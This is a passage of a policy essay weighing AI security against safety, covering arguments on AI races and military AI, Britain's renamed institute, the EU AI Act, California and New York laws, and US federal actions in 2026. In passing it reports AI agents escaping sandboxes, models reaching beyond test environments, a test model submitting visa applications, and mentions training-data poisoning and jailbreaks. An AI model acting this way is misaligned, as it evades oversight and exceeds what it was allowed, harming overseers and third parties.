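The clearest evidence that mandatory assessments can delay AI releases comes from China. Abiri cites research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that a mandatory security assessment held back ERNIE-Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, for roughly six months. If leads in AI last only months, as Abiri believes, a delay that long could erase one entirely.

But most leading Chinese models passed within weeks once regulators had standardised the paperwork. Much of the delay may therefore have come from introducing the rules rather than having them. China also narrowed the gap while it had binding rules for generative AI and the United States had no comparable federal statute. Rules evidently don't prevent a country from catching up, though China might have moved faster without them.

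Abiri's other evidence comes mostly from older industries. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months before reforms that began in 1992 to about 9.9 months in the decade to 2022. A British scheme that let financial companies test products under supervision cut authorisation time by 40 per cent. These examples show that good regulation is quicker than bad regulation, but they don't compare good regulation with no regulation, and ten months would be a very long wait for an AI developer. Abiri accepts that badly designed rules can be expensive. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the 2008 crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

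None of these cases measures how a safety rule affects a lead in frontier AI. The nearest evidence comes from OpenAI, which said that moving staff to security, safety and alignment after the Hugging Face break-in had significantly set back its research. Protection can therefore slow AI research, but part of this slowdown came from security work, which people who put national security first want more of.

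Aschenbrenner accepts some delay for the sake of security. He argues that the country would be better off if every AI company worked 10 per cent more slowly and kept its secrets than if they all worked at full speed and lost everything. At 90 per cent of normal speed, a year's research takes about 13.3 months, so a safety rule that delayed the same research by one month would slow it less than the security measures he recommends. He could reply that security measures also protect the country's lead, while a safety rule only reduces it. But he values the lead partly because it leaves time for safety, so he can't object to every rule that uses some of that time.

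Many safety rules would also have little effect on the AI race. A government could require a company to test how its chatbot answers people with epilepsy before selling it, and the company could still use the same model for research. The company would lose some revenue and engineering time. Whether that matters depends on the rule, so a general claim that safety reduces a lead isn't enough to settle whether to adopt a particular rule.

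### The gravest harms first

Even if safety rules cost nothing in speed, they need people to write and enforce them. The argument from scarce expertise starts there:

1. The gravest harms from AI, such as biological attacks or war between great powers, are matters for the state.
2. Few people understand both advanced AI and these dangers.
3. Governments should use scarce experts where the possible harm is greatest.
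4. They should therefore assign AI experts to national security before harm to individual users.

This way of thinking comes naturally to people who compare AI to nuclear weapons, as Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang did in a strategy paper in March 2025. But according to Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025), they warned that an American rush towards superintelligence could provoke a pre-emptive strike by a rival such as China. They expected a stalemate that they called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which any state that tries to build superintelligence alone faces cyberattacks or sabotage from the others.

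Several experts at RAND thought this too optimistic. Cloud computing lets developers spread their work over many sites, so a rival may have no single place to attack. States also struggled to judge their rivals' progress on nuclear weapons, and AI software is easier to hide.

The strategy also complicates the case for the strongest possible hardening. If peace depends on each state's ability to sabotage the others' projects, perfect protection for American laboratories would remove a restraint on the United States, and China might attack before the protection was complete. People who put dangers between states first can therefore still disagree about whether to race, harden or hold back.

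The main weakness of the priority argument is that ranking harms by gravity does not show that work on the gravest harms would reduce the others. A treaty that prevented an AI-assisted war would not correct an AI system's medical dosing errors. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar point about the AI race with China before he testified to Congress in June 2025. He expected the United States to win, but said that "a whole pile of other work" would remain, according to Semafor's *Beating China in AI is half the battle* (2025).

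Premise 3 is also doubtful. The best use of one more expert depends on how much harm that person can prevent, and a larger danger isn't always easier to reduce. Suppose that an AI-assisted biological attack would kill a million people and has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year, which makes 1,000 expected deaths a year, and that bad chatbot advice causes 100 deaths a year. If one more expert could reduce the chance of an attack by a hundredth, that would save 10 expected lives a year, while the same person might save 50 by halving the deaths from bad advice. If the expert could reduce the chance of an attack by a tenth, that would save 100 expected lives a year, and working on attacks would be better. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but knowing which harm is larger isn't enough to decide where the expert should work.

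Security and safety work often need different experts. The clinicians who helped OpenAI write better answers about suicide could not have secured its data centres. A shortage matters most among experts who could do either job, such as engineers who test models.

Experts can't settle the ranking by themselves either. Khlaaf and West cite Chauncey Starr's principle that in a democracy, technical experts should measure risks and society should decide which ones are acceptable. If officials tolerate more harm to chatbot users in order to reduce the chance of war, they are making a political decision, and the people who bear that harm should have a say in it.

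The ranking can mislead even those who care only about national security. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that American policy has wrongly assumed that danger grows with the computing power used to train a model. Ukraine's army uses models about 1,000 times smaller than the smallest large language models, on chips roughly 14 times less powerful than the advanced chips America has tried to keep from China. There is also a dataset of Chinese origin for training software to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. A government that sent all its experts to guard frontier models might miss weapons like these.

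### Lower safety thresholds for military AI

Khlaaf and West more directly challenge the idea that safety can wait. They argue that armed forces weaken national security when they lower their safety standards to adopt AI quickly.

The argument starts from how engineers approve dangerous systems. Elected bodies and regulators decide how much risk society will tolerate in a particular use, and engineers must then provide evidence that the system stays within that limit. One common scale, the safety integrity level, classifies systems by how often they fail when called upon. A system at the highest level fails between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands, while one at the lowest fails between once in 10 and once in 100.

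Khlaaf and West say that AI companies have replaced this process with general tests of a model's capabilities. Such tests may show that a model is good at puzzles, but not that it can identify targets in a particular war. Aviation regulators, by contrast, approve a specific aircraft design for a specific purpose rather than certifying vehicles in general. Armed forces that rely on general tests may deploy systems that fail in battle or that an enemy can manipulate.

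Khlaaf and West offer three kinds of evidence, the first of which is technical. Researchers have shown that an attacker can poison the public data used to train models, and they have extracted private information from trained models. Military systems may use the same models as commercial ones, so they could have the same weaknesses. This makes such attacks on military systems plausible, but Khlaaf and West don't describe an enemy carrying one out.

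Their evidence about procurement concerns Task Force Lima, which the US Defense Department set up to work out how to evaluate such models. The US Navy's chief information officer meanwhile warned that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases". The task force ended with the creation of a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation", and the department has published little about how that unit will test systems. This change suggests that the department was putting speed ahead of caution. It doesn't show that an unsafe system entered service or that American forces became weaker as a result.

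The evidence closest to actual harm comes from Gaza. Israeli forces used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations, although such models were known to perform poorly in Arabic. A separate algorithm estimated how many civilians were near a target by counting mobile phones, without allowing for phones that were switched off or children who had none. Such an undercount makes an attack look less deadly than it will be. Khlaaf and West connect these systems to the high civilian death toll and to possible violations of the laws of war.

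This is serious evidence that unreliable AI can endanger civilians. Showing that it made Israel less secure would also require knowing how the systems affected the country's military and diplomatic position, and how the same forces would have performed without them. Khlaaf and West reject human performance as the standard because AI fails in different ways from people. That is reasonable for an engineer setting a safety limit, but a commander choosing between an imperfect translation and none needs the comparison.

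Another of their premises, stated in 2025, was that models of this type can't solve tasks outside their training data. OpenAI's agents have since escaped from a sandbox through previously unknown flaws, which is hard to reconcile with such a firm limit. But greater capability doesn't make a system reliable, and the agents' behaviour gives a military commander a new reason to want evidence before trusting such a system.

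The claim that lower thresholds have already weakened national security is therefore unproven. The narrower claim that some safety interventions are part of military strength is much stronger, because soldiers depend on equipment that works. A government that dropped those interventions for speed would undermine its own aim. This doesn't refute Aschenbrenner's case for guarding model weights, since a country can protect a model from spies and still test it properly before using it in war.

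### What calling AI a security matter does

All three arguments for putting national security first involve describing AI as a threat to the nation. Scholars of international relations call this securitisation, which Gupta and Reddie describe as framing an issue as an existential threat to justify extraordinary measures. The term refers to the political effect of the framing, so it applies whether or not the threat is real.

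Describing the threat may even help create it. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a forum essay, calls his account of the race "performative", meaning it makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. If American officials prepare for a race because they expect one, Chinese officials have a reason to do the same. The essay draws on Nathan Sears, who argued in 2023 that 20th-century governments failed to remove threats to all of humanity because they thought mainly about defending their own nations. Aschenbrenner could answer that China would pursue AI whatever Americans wrote, but there is no way to test this.

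There is a good practical case for securitisation. It gets the attention of presidents and intelligence chiefs, and can bring defence funding to work that companies would not pay for. Intelligence agencies can vet their staff in ways that private companies can't, and few companies know as much about foreign hackers. Politicians who disagree about regulation tend to agree about China. Abiri quotes senior figures in both parties who say that America must win or lead, and Wiblin estimates that some security measures could get the votes of 70 to 90 senators.

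Policies framed as national security can include safety measures. The Super Intelligence Force's charter proposes examining whether AI companies should be legally required to report break-ins and attempts to bypass their safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Reports on failed safeguards could help protect ordinary users as well as the state.

Companies can easily invoke national security in other policy disputes. Semafor reports that OpenAI has argued the race with China is "effectively over" if American companies can't train models on copyrighted work while Chinese companies can. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Copyright and monopoly are ordinary political issues, and appealing to national survival makes it harder to argue the other side.

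The national security label also doesn't guarantee a steady policy. According to Gupta and Reddie, the US Commerce Department introduced worldwide limits on advanced chips and model weights in January 2025, then announced within four months that it would withdraw them because of the burden on industry and diplomacy. That December, the government allowed sales of powerful chips to approved customers in China in return for a share of the revenue. A new administration may have good reasons to change its mind, but Gupta and Reddie argue that nobody had defined the harm the limits were supposed to prevent, so officials could call almost any threshold a security measure.

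Secrecy is another drawback. Khlaaf and West warn that outsiders may be unable to check military AI at all, because companies keep their models secret and governments classify how they use them. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. It recommends guarding the weights while telling the public what the latest systems can do and letting scientists criticise the case for their safety. This would preserve most of the benefit of hardening, although rivals might learn from the published details what was worth stealing.

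Critics also fear that treating AI as a security issue narrows the range of harms that governments consider, as the British institute's exclusion of bias suggests. The American evidence is mixed. The Super Intelligence Force commissioned a study of AI's risks at its first meeting, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The study's three parts cover cyber threats and essential infrastructure; biological dangers and technology with both peaceful and harmful uses; and who controls AI models and is accountable for them. None obviously covers a chatbot's effect on a vulnerable user. But the force must also cover civil liberties in its own report, and one of the force's vice-chairs heads the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law.

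The Justice Department's plans fit the critics' fear better. It has set up a task force to protect American leadership in AI against misuse by foreign states, international criminals, and people or companies that break the law. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force will also advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Prosecutors look for a wrongdoer, so a death like Bowen Wan's would fall within their remit only if they thought OpenAI had broken the law.

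## What governments and laws have done

If Premise 5 is right, a government that counts security as safety, or safety as security, should leave some harm with nobody working on it. Testing this means finding out whether officials dropped or relaxed one task because they had taken on the other, and whether anyone else then did the dropped task. Britain is a natural place to start because its government replaced "safety" with "security" in the name of a public body.

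### Britain renames its institute

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Kyle (2025) gave his reasons ten days later in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks "with security implications", and that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months. He set up a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, and told the institute to test models wherever they came from. He warned that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious users. His idea of security therefore included misalignment, which a company can't prevent by guarding its weights from thieves.

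Kyle said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In a written statement, published as UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said his department dealt with these issues "in other places". He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports projects to reduce bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance (ways to check that organisations adopt AI safely).

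Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, thought that dropping the agency's focus on bias might leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed". According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he cited scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for such harms. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called security and transparency "mutually reinforcing", which makes them complements rather than substitutes. He argued that if the government stopped examining the data used to train models, it might leave decisions about that data to the most powerful internet platforms.

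Birtwistle was describing the gap that follows from premise 5. In response, the department's spokesperson told UKTN that bias and freedom of speech had "never been priorities for the Institute". This is hard to reconcile with Rishi Sunak's promise, when he founded the institute as prime minister in 2023, that it would explore risks including "social harms like bias and misinformation". But both accounts may be right, since a subject can be part of an institute's remit and still get little of its time. In that case, the renaming mainly withdrew a promise to work on these subjects and ended little existing work.

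The institute's published work suggests that critics were right about bias but that the change was narrower than the new name implied. Before February 2025, the institute had tested new models with its American counterpart before their release, published a free tool for such tests, and studied AI's effects on society. It continued all three kinds of work afterwards. In July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research. That December it reported a survey in which about a third of British participants said they had used AI for emotional purposes in the previous year. Its persuasion experiments with Oxford and its investigation of Mythos 5 followed in 2026 and, like the earlier projects, were not about preventing theft.

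By contrast, nobody clearly took over the work on bias. Kyle named no body that would test frontier models for bias in the institute's place. The Fairness Innovation Challenge opened in 2023, so the government did not create it to fill the gap. It funds projects on bias in particular uses, such as recruitment and healthcare, while the institute tests the most capable models, often before release. Britain's equality and data protection regulators can act against an employer or lender whose software discriminates, but usually only after the software is in use.

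The British case therefore gives premise 5 limited support. Officials used the word "security" to justify leaving out a kind of harm, and the alternatives they named served a different purpose. Nobody has measured how much discrimination resulted, and the institute might have done little about it under its old name. The institute also cannot compel companies to act, so its remit affects what the government knows more than what companies must do. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights addressed this lack of power in September 2026, when it called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator.

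In June 2025, the US Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and directed it towards cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and risks from foreign AI. As in Britain, the institute's new name did not describe its work well. The name contains neither "safety" nor "security", but later that year CAISI tested the safeguards on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and reported that the models were much easier to jailbreak than American ones.

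### Europe: separate duties in one article

Statutes provide a better test, because they set out what a company has to do and whether doing one thing excuses it from another. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A company that provides such a model must:

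- (a) evaluate the model, including by testing it with hostile inputs;
- (b) assess and reduce systemic risks at the level of the EU;
- (c) keep track of serious incidents and report them;
- (d) ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Duty (d) is about security, and the other three mostly concern harm to people and society. All four apply at once, so a company that meets (d) with perfect cybersecurity still has to meet (a), (b) and (c).

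A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter contains ten commitments. Commitment 5 covers safety measures, such as filtering a model's inputs and outputs or training it to refuse certain requests, and companies must make these robust against people who try to get round them. Commitment 6 covers security. Companies must first set a "security goal" that states which attackers they mean to stop, and these must include outsiders who don't work for a state, as well as insiders.

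The code also exempts a company from Commitment 6 for any model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download because, as in the three-route model, a thief would gain little. Commitment 5 still applies, since users of the weaker model can still receive dangerous advice. The exemption shows that a law can account for how security and safety measures interact without treating one as a replacement for the other. No clause excuses a company from safety measures because its security is good.

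Commitment 4 is the one place where a company might still trade safety measures for security measures. Under it, the company must judge whether the systemic risk from a model is acceptable overall, and both kinds of measure affect the answer. An optimistic company could let strong security make up for weak safeguards, but Commitments 5 and 6 limit this by requiring adequate measures of each kind.

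The code also sets different deadlines for a first report of a serious incident, depending on the type of harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of weights, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. It must report a death even if there was no security breach, though it has longer to do so than for a theft. The shorter deadline for theft may be reasonable if quick action can limit what the thief does next.

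A medication schedule that endangers one person fits none of the four systemic risks that the code says companies must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, mainly of large populations or important decision-makers. The EU deals with individual cases partly through its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Under the directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective can consider whether it met safety-related cybersecurity requirements. A security flaw can therefore make a product legally defective, but fixing the flaw doesn't ensure that the product gives sound advice.

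### California and New York: separate laws

California divided the subject between two laws signed in the autumn of 2025. One of them, SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, though most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer assesses dangerous capabilities and reduces the risk from them. However thorough that part is, the framework must also describe the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased weights from unauthorised change or transfer, and thorough cybersecurity doesn't remove the need for the first part.

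SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must either threaten more than 50 people with death or serious injury or cause more than $1 billion of damage. It must also happen in certain ways, such as through help with a weapon of mass destruction or a model escaping its developer's control. Repeated harm to individuals does not meet this definition, however large the total. If a chatbot's advice killed 1,000 people in separate conversations, for example, each death would count as a separate incident, so the risk would not be catastrophic under the law.

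There is also a gap on the security side. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. These include the theft of a model's weights, but only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model unnoticed, as in the opening example, the developer would not have to report the theft under this rule even after discovering it. Other laws might require a report, such as the rules on what listed companies must tell investors. Critics of security-first policy usually worry that lawmakers will assume security measures cover safety, but this part of SB 53 means it would also be a mistake to assume that a safety law automatically covers espionage.

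The second law, SB 243, covers companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that can meet a user's social needs through a continuing relationship. Operators must have a protocol for stopping their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a child, it must remind the child at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's suicide prevention office. Anyone injured by a violation can sue. The law has no requirements about model weights, and it sets no minimum scale of harm.

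Bowen Wan's case would be hard to fit under either law. One death is too few for SB 53. SB 243 is aimed at suicide and self-harm, while Wan's parents say their daughter followed a plan for coming off a medicine. Whether a general assistant such as ChatGPT counts as a companion may also depend on how a person uses it. Her parents are relying on older law about negligence and defective products, which courts may or may not use to fill the gap between the two laws.

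New York's RAISE Act resembles California's SB 53. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 required developers to report theft of model weights if it showed an increased risk of "critical harm", even if no one had been injured. Amendments sought by Governor Kathy Hochul later brought the act closer to California's. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The main duties start on 1 January 2027, so there is no record yet of how well they work. New York's own law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts.

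| Law | Security duties | Duties about harm to people | Can one count towards the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risk, report serious incidents | No, though both affect the judgement of overall risk |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow practices for protecting unreleased weights | Publish and follow practices for reducing catastrophic risk | No, but each developer chooses its own practices |
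| California SB 243 | None | Suicide protocol, disclosure, breaks for children | No, because there is no security duty to credit |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports | No, but each developer chooses its own practices |

None of these laws formally lets a company substitute one kind of measure for the other, which is evidence against the view that governments routinely confuse the two. The gaps come from cases each law leaves out, such as harm to a single victim under SB 53, an adult who takes bad medical advice under SB 243, and a theft that has not yet hurt anyone. Premise 5 is about counting one kind of measure as the other, so not every gap in AI law is evidence for it.

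### The White House Accord

The US federal government has taken a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists their companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

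The signatories of the White House AI accord promised four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outsider also assesses it, and a board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed. The monitoring is to cover "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Companies must also ensure that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. That clause followed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that some models had reached beyond their test environments.

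None of the four layers mentions the theft of model weights. The Accord is mainly about misuse and misalignment, so it is closer to a safety agreement than a security one. This would surprise anyone who expected the Trump administration to protect the laboratories and ignore the models' behaviour.

Harm to individuals is less visible in the Accord. The word "like" leaves its list of areas open, and it begins with a general promise to ensure that the companies' technology "behaves as intended". But the outside assessor checks whether a company's controls are working as the company planned. If a developer has no control on medical advice, the assessor has none to check, and a chatbot that agrees too readily with its users may be behaving much as its developer intended.

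The Accord is not legally enforceable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it creates no government-appointed auditor and sets no common testing method. Each company can therefore choose who examines it and how. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and its text states that turning the steps into law may later make sense. Zuckerberg described it as a starting point for industry-wide standards. That seems fair, because the companies agreed to meet regularly to write those standards.

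On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order's text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the same legal meaning as the old one. This renaming was broader than Britain's, but it did not change any company's duties.

### The Super Intelligence Force

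Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days after the signing. Clayton chairs it, and its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

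The Super Intelligence Force's first task is to keep the United States in the lead. But Trump also told it to coordinate the government's dealings with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and infrastructure companies, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Its leaders could treat the inclusion of consumers as a reason to look at chatbot harm.

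The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for it to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend a federal role. That period ends in mid-February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how the leaders divided some of the work. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the Accord. Michael is building a system through which AI companies will warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late warnings. Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

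Michael's system could help considerably, because a government that heard early about incidents like the Hugging Face break-in could warn other possible victims. The named categories also include jailbreaks, so the system should collect evidence about safeguards as well as intrusions. But when a user follows bad advice from a working chatbot, there is no breach, hack or jailbreak to report. Unless "other problems" covers such cases, the user's family may have lawyers working on the case before the government learns of it.

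The Force works only under existing authorities, and Stan reports that its first meeting didn't discuss new laws or rules. Existing authorities may matter, since Ferguson's agency can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices. When the Force reports, it will be clearer whether it is considering harm to consumers. Its leadership suggests that intelligence and defence will have a strong influence, but doesn't show what the Force will decide.

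### Washington against the states

The federal attempt to override, or "preempt", state AI laws is a more direct test of premise 5 than the Accord, because most American duties about harm to individuals come from the states. A preempted state law no longer applies, even if the federal law does less about the same harm.

The first attempt to block state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that aimed to sustain American dominance in AI through a light national policy. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the order directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous"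 laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules could override a law such as Colorado's by implication. EPIC, a privacy group, says that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to preempt state law.

Colorado is the best evidence that these efforts have done harm. Its 2024 AI Act required developers and users of AI in important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to guard against discrimination. xAI and the Justice Department sued. Before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act in May 2026 with one based mainly on notifying people. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

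Critics of securitisation fear that policies justified by national strength will end duties that protect individuals, and this looks like an example. But the lawsuits were not the only pressure on Colorado. Its legislature had already postponed the act in 2025, after companies complained about the cost of complying. Colorado also replaced the testing duties with a weaker safety measure, not a security measure. The case shows that a goal such as leadership can push safety duties aside, but it doesn't show officials treating better security as a substitute for fair hiring software.

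ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that the Justice Department's new Super Intelligence Task Force has since absorbed an AI task force announced in January 2026, along with its staff and open matters. The older task force appears to be the one that the December order created to challenge the states. If so, the same unit now coordinates cases against criminals who misuse AI and against states that regulate it.

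Congress has been considering a narrower form of preemption. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft in June 2026 that would have blocked some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. Like SB 53, it covers only developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would require safety assessments, independent audits and incident reports. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

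In return, states could not place "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The bill would not affect laws that apply to everyone, rules for those who deploy or use AI, or protections for minors. A lawsuit like the Wan family's should survive because negligence law applies to everyone. State rules for children's chatbots should also survive.

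New state rules to protect adults are less certain. OpenAI develops its models and also runs the chatbot that people use. If a state required it to publish how often its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, a court would have to decide whether this was a permitted rule for deployers or a forbidden rule about developers' risk transparency. If the court chose the second reading, a federal law on catastrophic risk would have blocked a state law on individual harm without replacing it, which would be an example of the gap in premise 5.

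The industry has a serious argument for one national rule. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, says companies face conflicting state requirements, such as laws that make a service check its users' ages while restricting the personal information it could collect or keep to do so. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports his warning that small businesses could leave some states. The age-check example is a real conflict between safety and security, because records of identity documents help protect children but also attract thieves. A single legislature could decide how to balance the two. But Schruers's group weakens its case by estimating that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. The figure rests on the group's own assumptions, and most of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption,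 according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The November elections changed the prospects for preemption. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would override state laws less protective than the federal one but leave more protective ones in force. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Trump could also veto the bill, and overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, many more than the Democrats have. As of early December 2026, no federal statute had preempted state AI laws in general.

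### What the next law has to settle

A legislature that wants to avoid these gaps has to decide whether to write separate duties for security and safety. The EU's Article 55 does this briefly. A law can still relax the security duty for a specific reason, as with the exemption for models weaker than a freely available one. The company then has to show that theft would add little danger, and the public does not have to prove otherwise.

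Requiring developers to guard their weights and respond well to distressed users may not be enough, because an AI agent can break into someone else's computers even when its developer's weights are safe and its own users are unharmed. Several bills in Congress address this harm to outsiders. Crowell & Moring describe the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, which would let victims of hacking by agents sue the agents' developers or operators. Another bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would direct the standards agency NIST to write standards for organisations that use agents, including several layers of protection. Such laws would be more useful to Hugging Face than requiring OpenAI to meet either of those duties.

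Separate duties achieve little if an auditor merges them into one grade. Suppose an auditor scores a company 95 out of 100 for weight security and 35 for safeguards, and the pass mark is 60. The average is 65, so the company passes. If it had to score at least 60 on each, it would fail on safeguards and know what to fix. Averaging would make the mistake described in premise 5, because each extra point for security would offset a missing point for safety.

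The methods also have to differ, because searching for the worst case suits tests against attackers, while sampling suits tests for ordinary users. A test of medical advice should include people with rare conditions and, where possible, track what happened to them. Under the Accord, companies and the assessors they choose decide such questions. The companies have agreed to write common standards, and they could start without any new law by reporting results for attackers and ordinary users separately.

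The choice between one regulator and several is harder. A single regulator, which Parliament's human rights committee wants, could spot conflicts that separate bodies miss, such as a privacy rule that makes age checks difficult. It would also give companies and victims one place to go. But it might neglect whatever its leaders know least about. The Super Intelligence Force, though not a regulator, illustrates this problem because an intelligence chief leads it and consumers are one item on a long list. A single regulator would need a separate budget and a named official for harm to individuals, so that staff who deal with complaints about chatbots couldn't be quietly reassigned after an alarming report about espionage.

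Dividing oversight among several regulators can let each use the experts it already has. California sends reports about catastrophic incidents to its emergency office and reports about suicide protocols to its suicide prevention office. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposes a similar division between levels of government, in which states would keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government would handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. This suits the clear cases, but a jailbreak that helps a fraudster today may help someone build a weapon next year, so the regulators would have to share reports. Fiefia's examples also don't mention adults who get bad medical advice, so the plan would need to cover them.

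The problem is sharpest under floor preemption, because somebody has to decide which law is "more protective". Suppose a federal law has strict rules on protecting model weights and none on chatbots, while a state law has strict rules on chatbots and weak ones on weights. Neither is more protective overall unless a court decides how to weigh security against safety. If the court decided that the federal law was more protective, the state's chatbot rules would be preempted, and no federal rules would replace them. Congress could prevent this by telling courts to compare the laws one duty at a time. The federal rules on weights would then replace the state's weaker ones, and the state's chatbot rules would stay in force.
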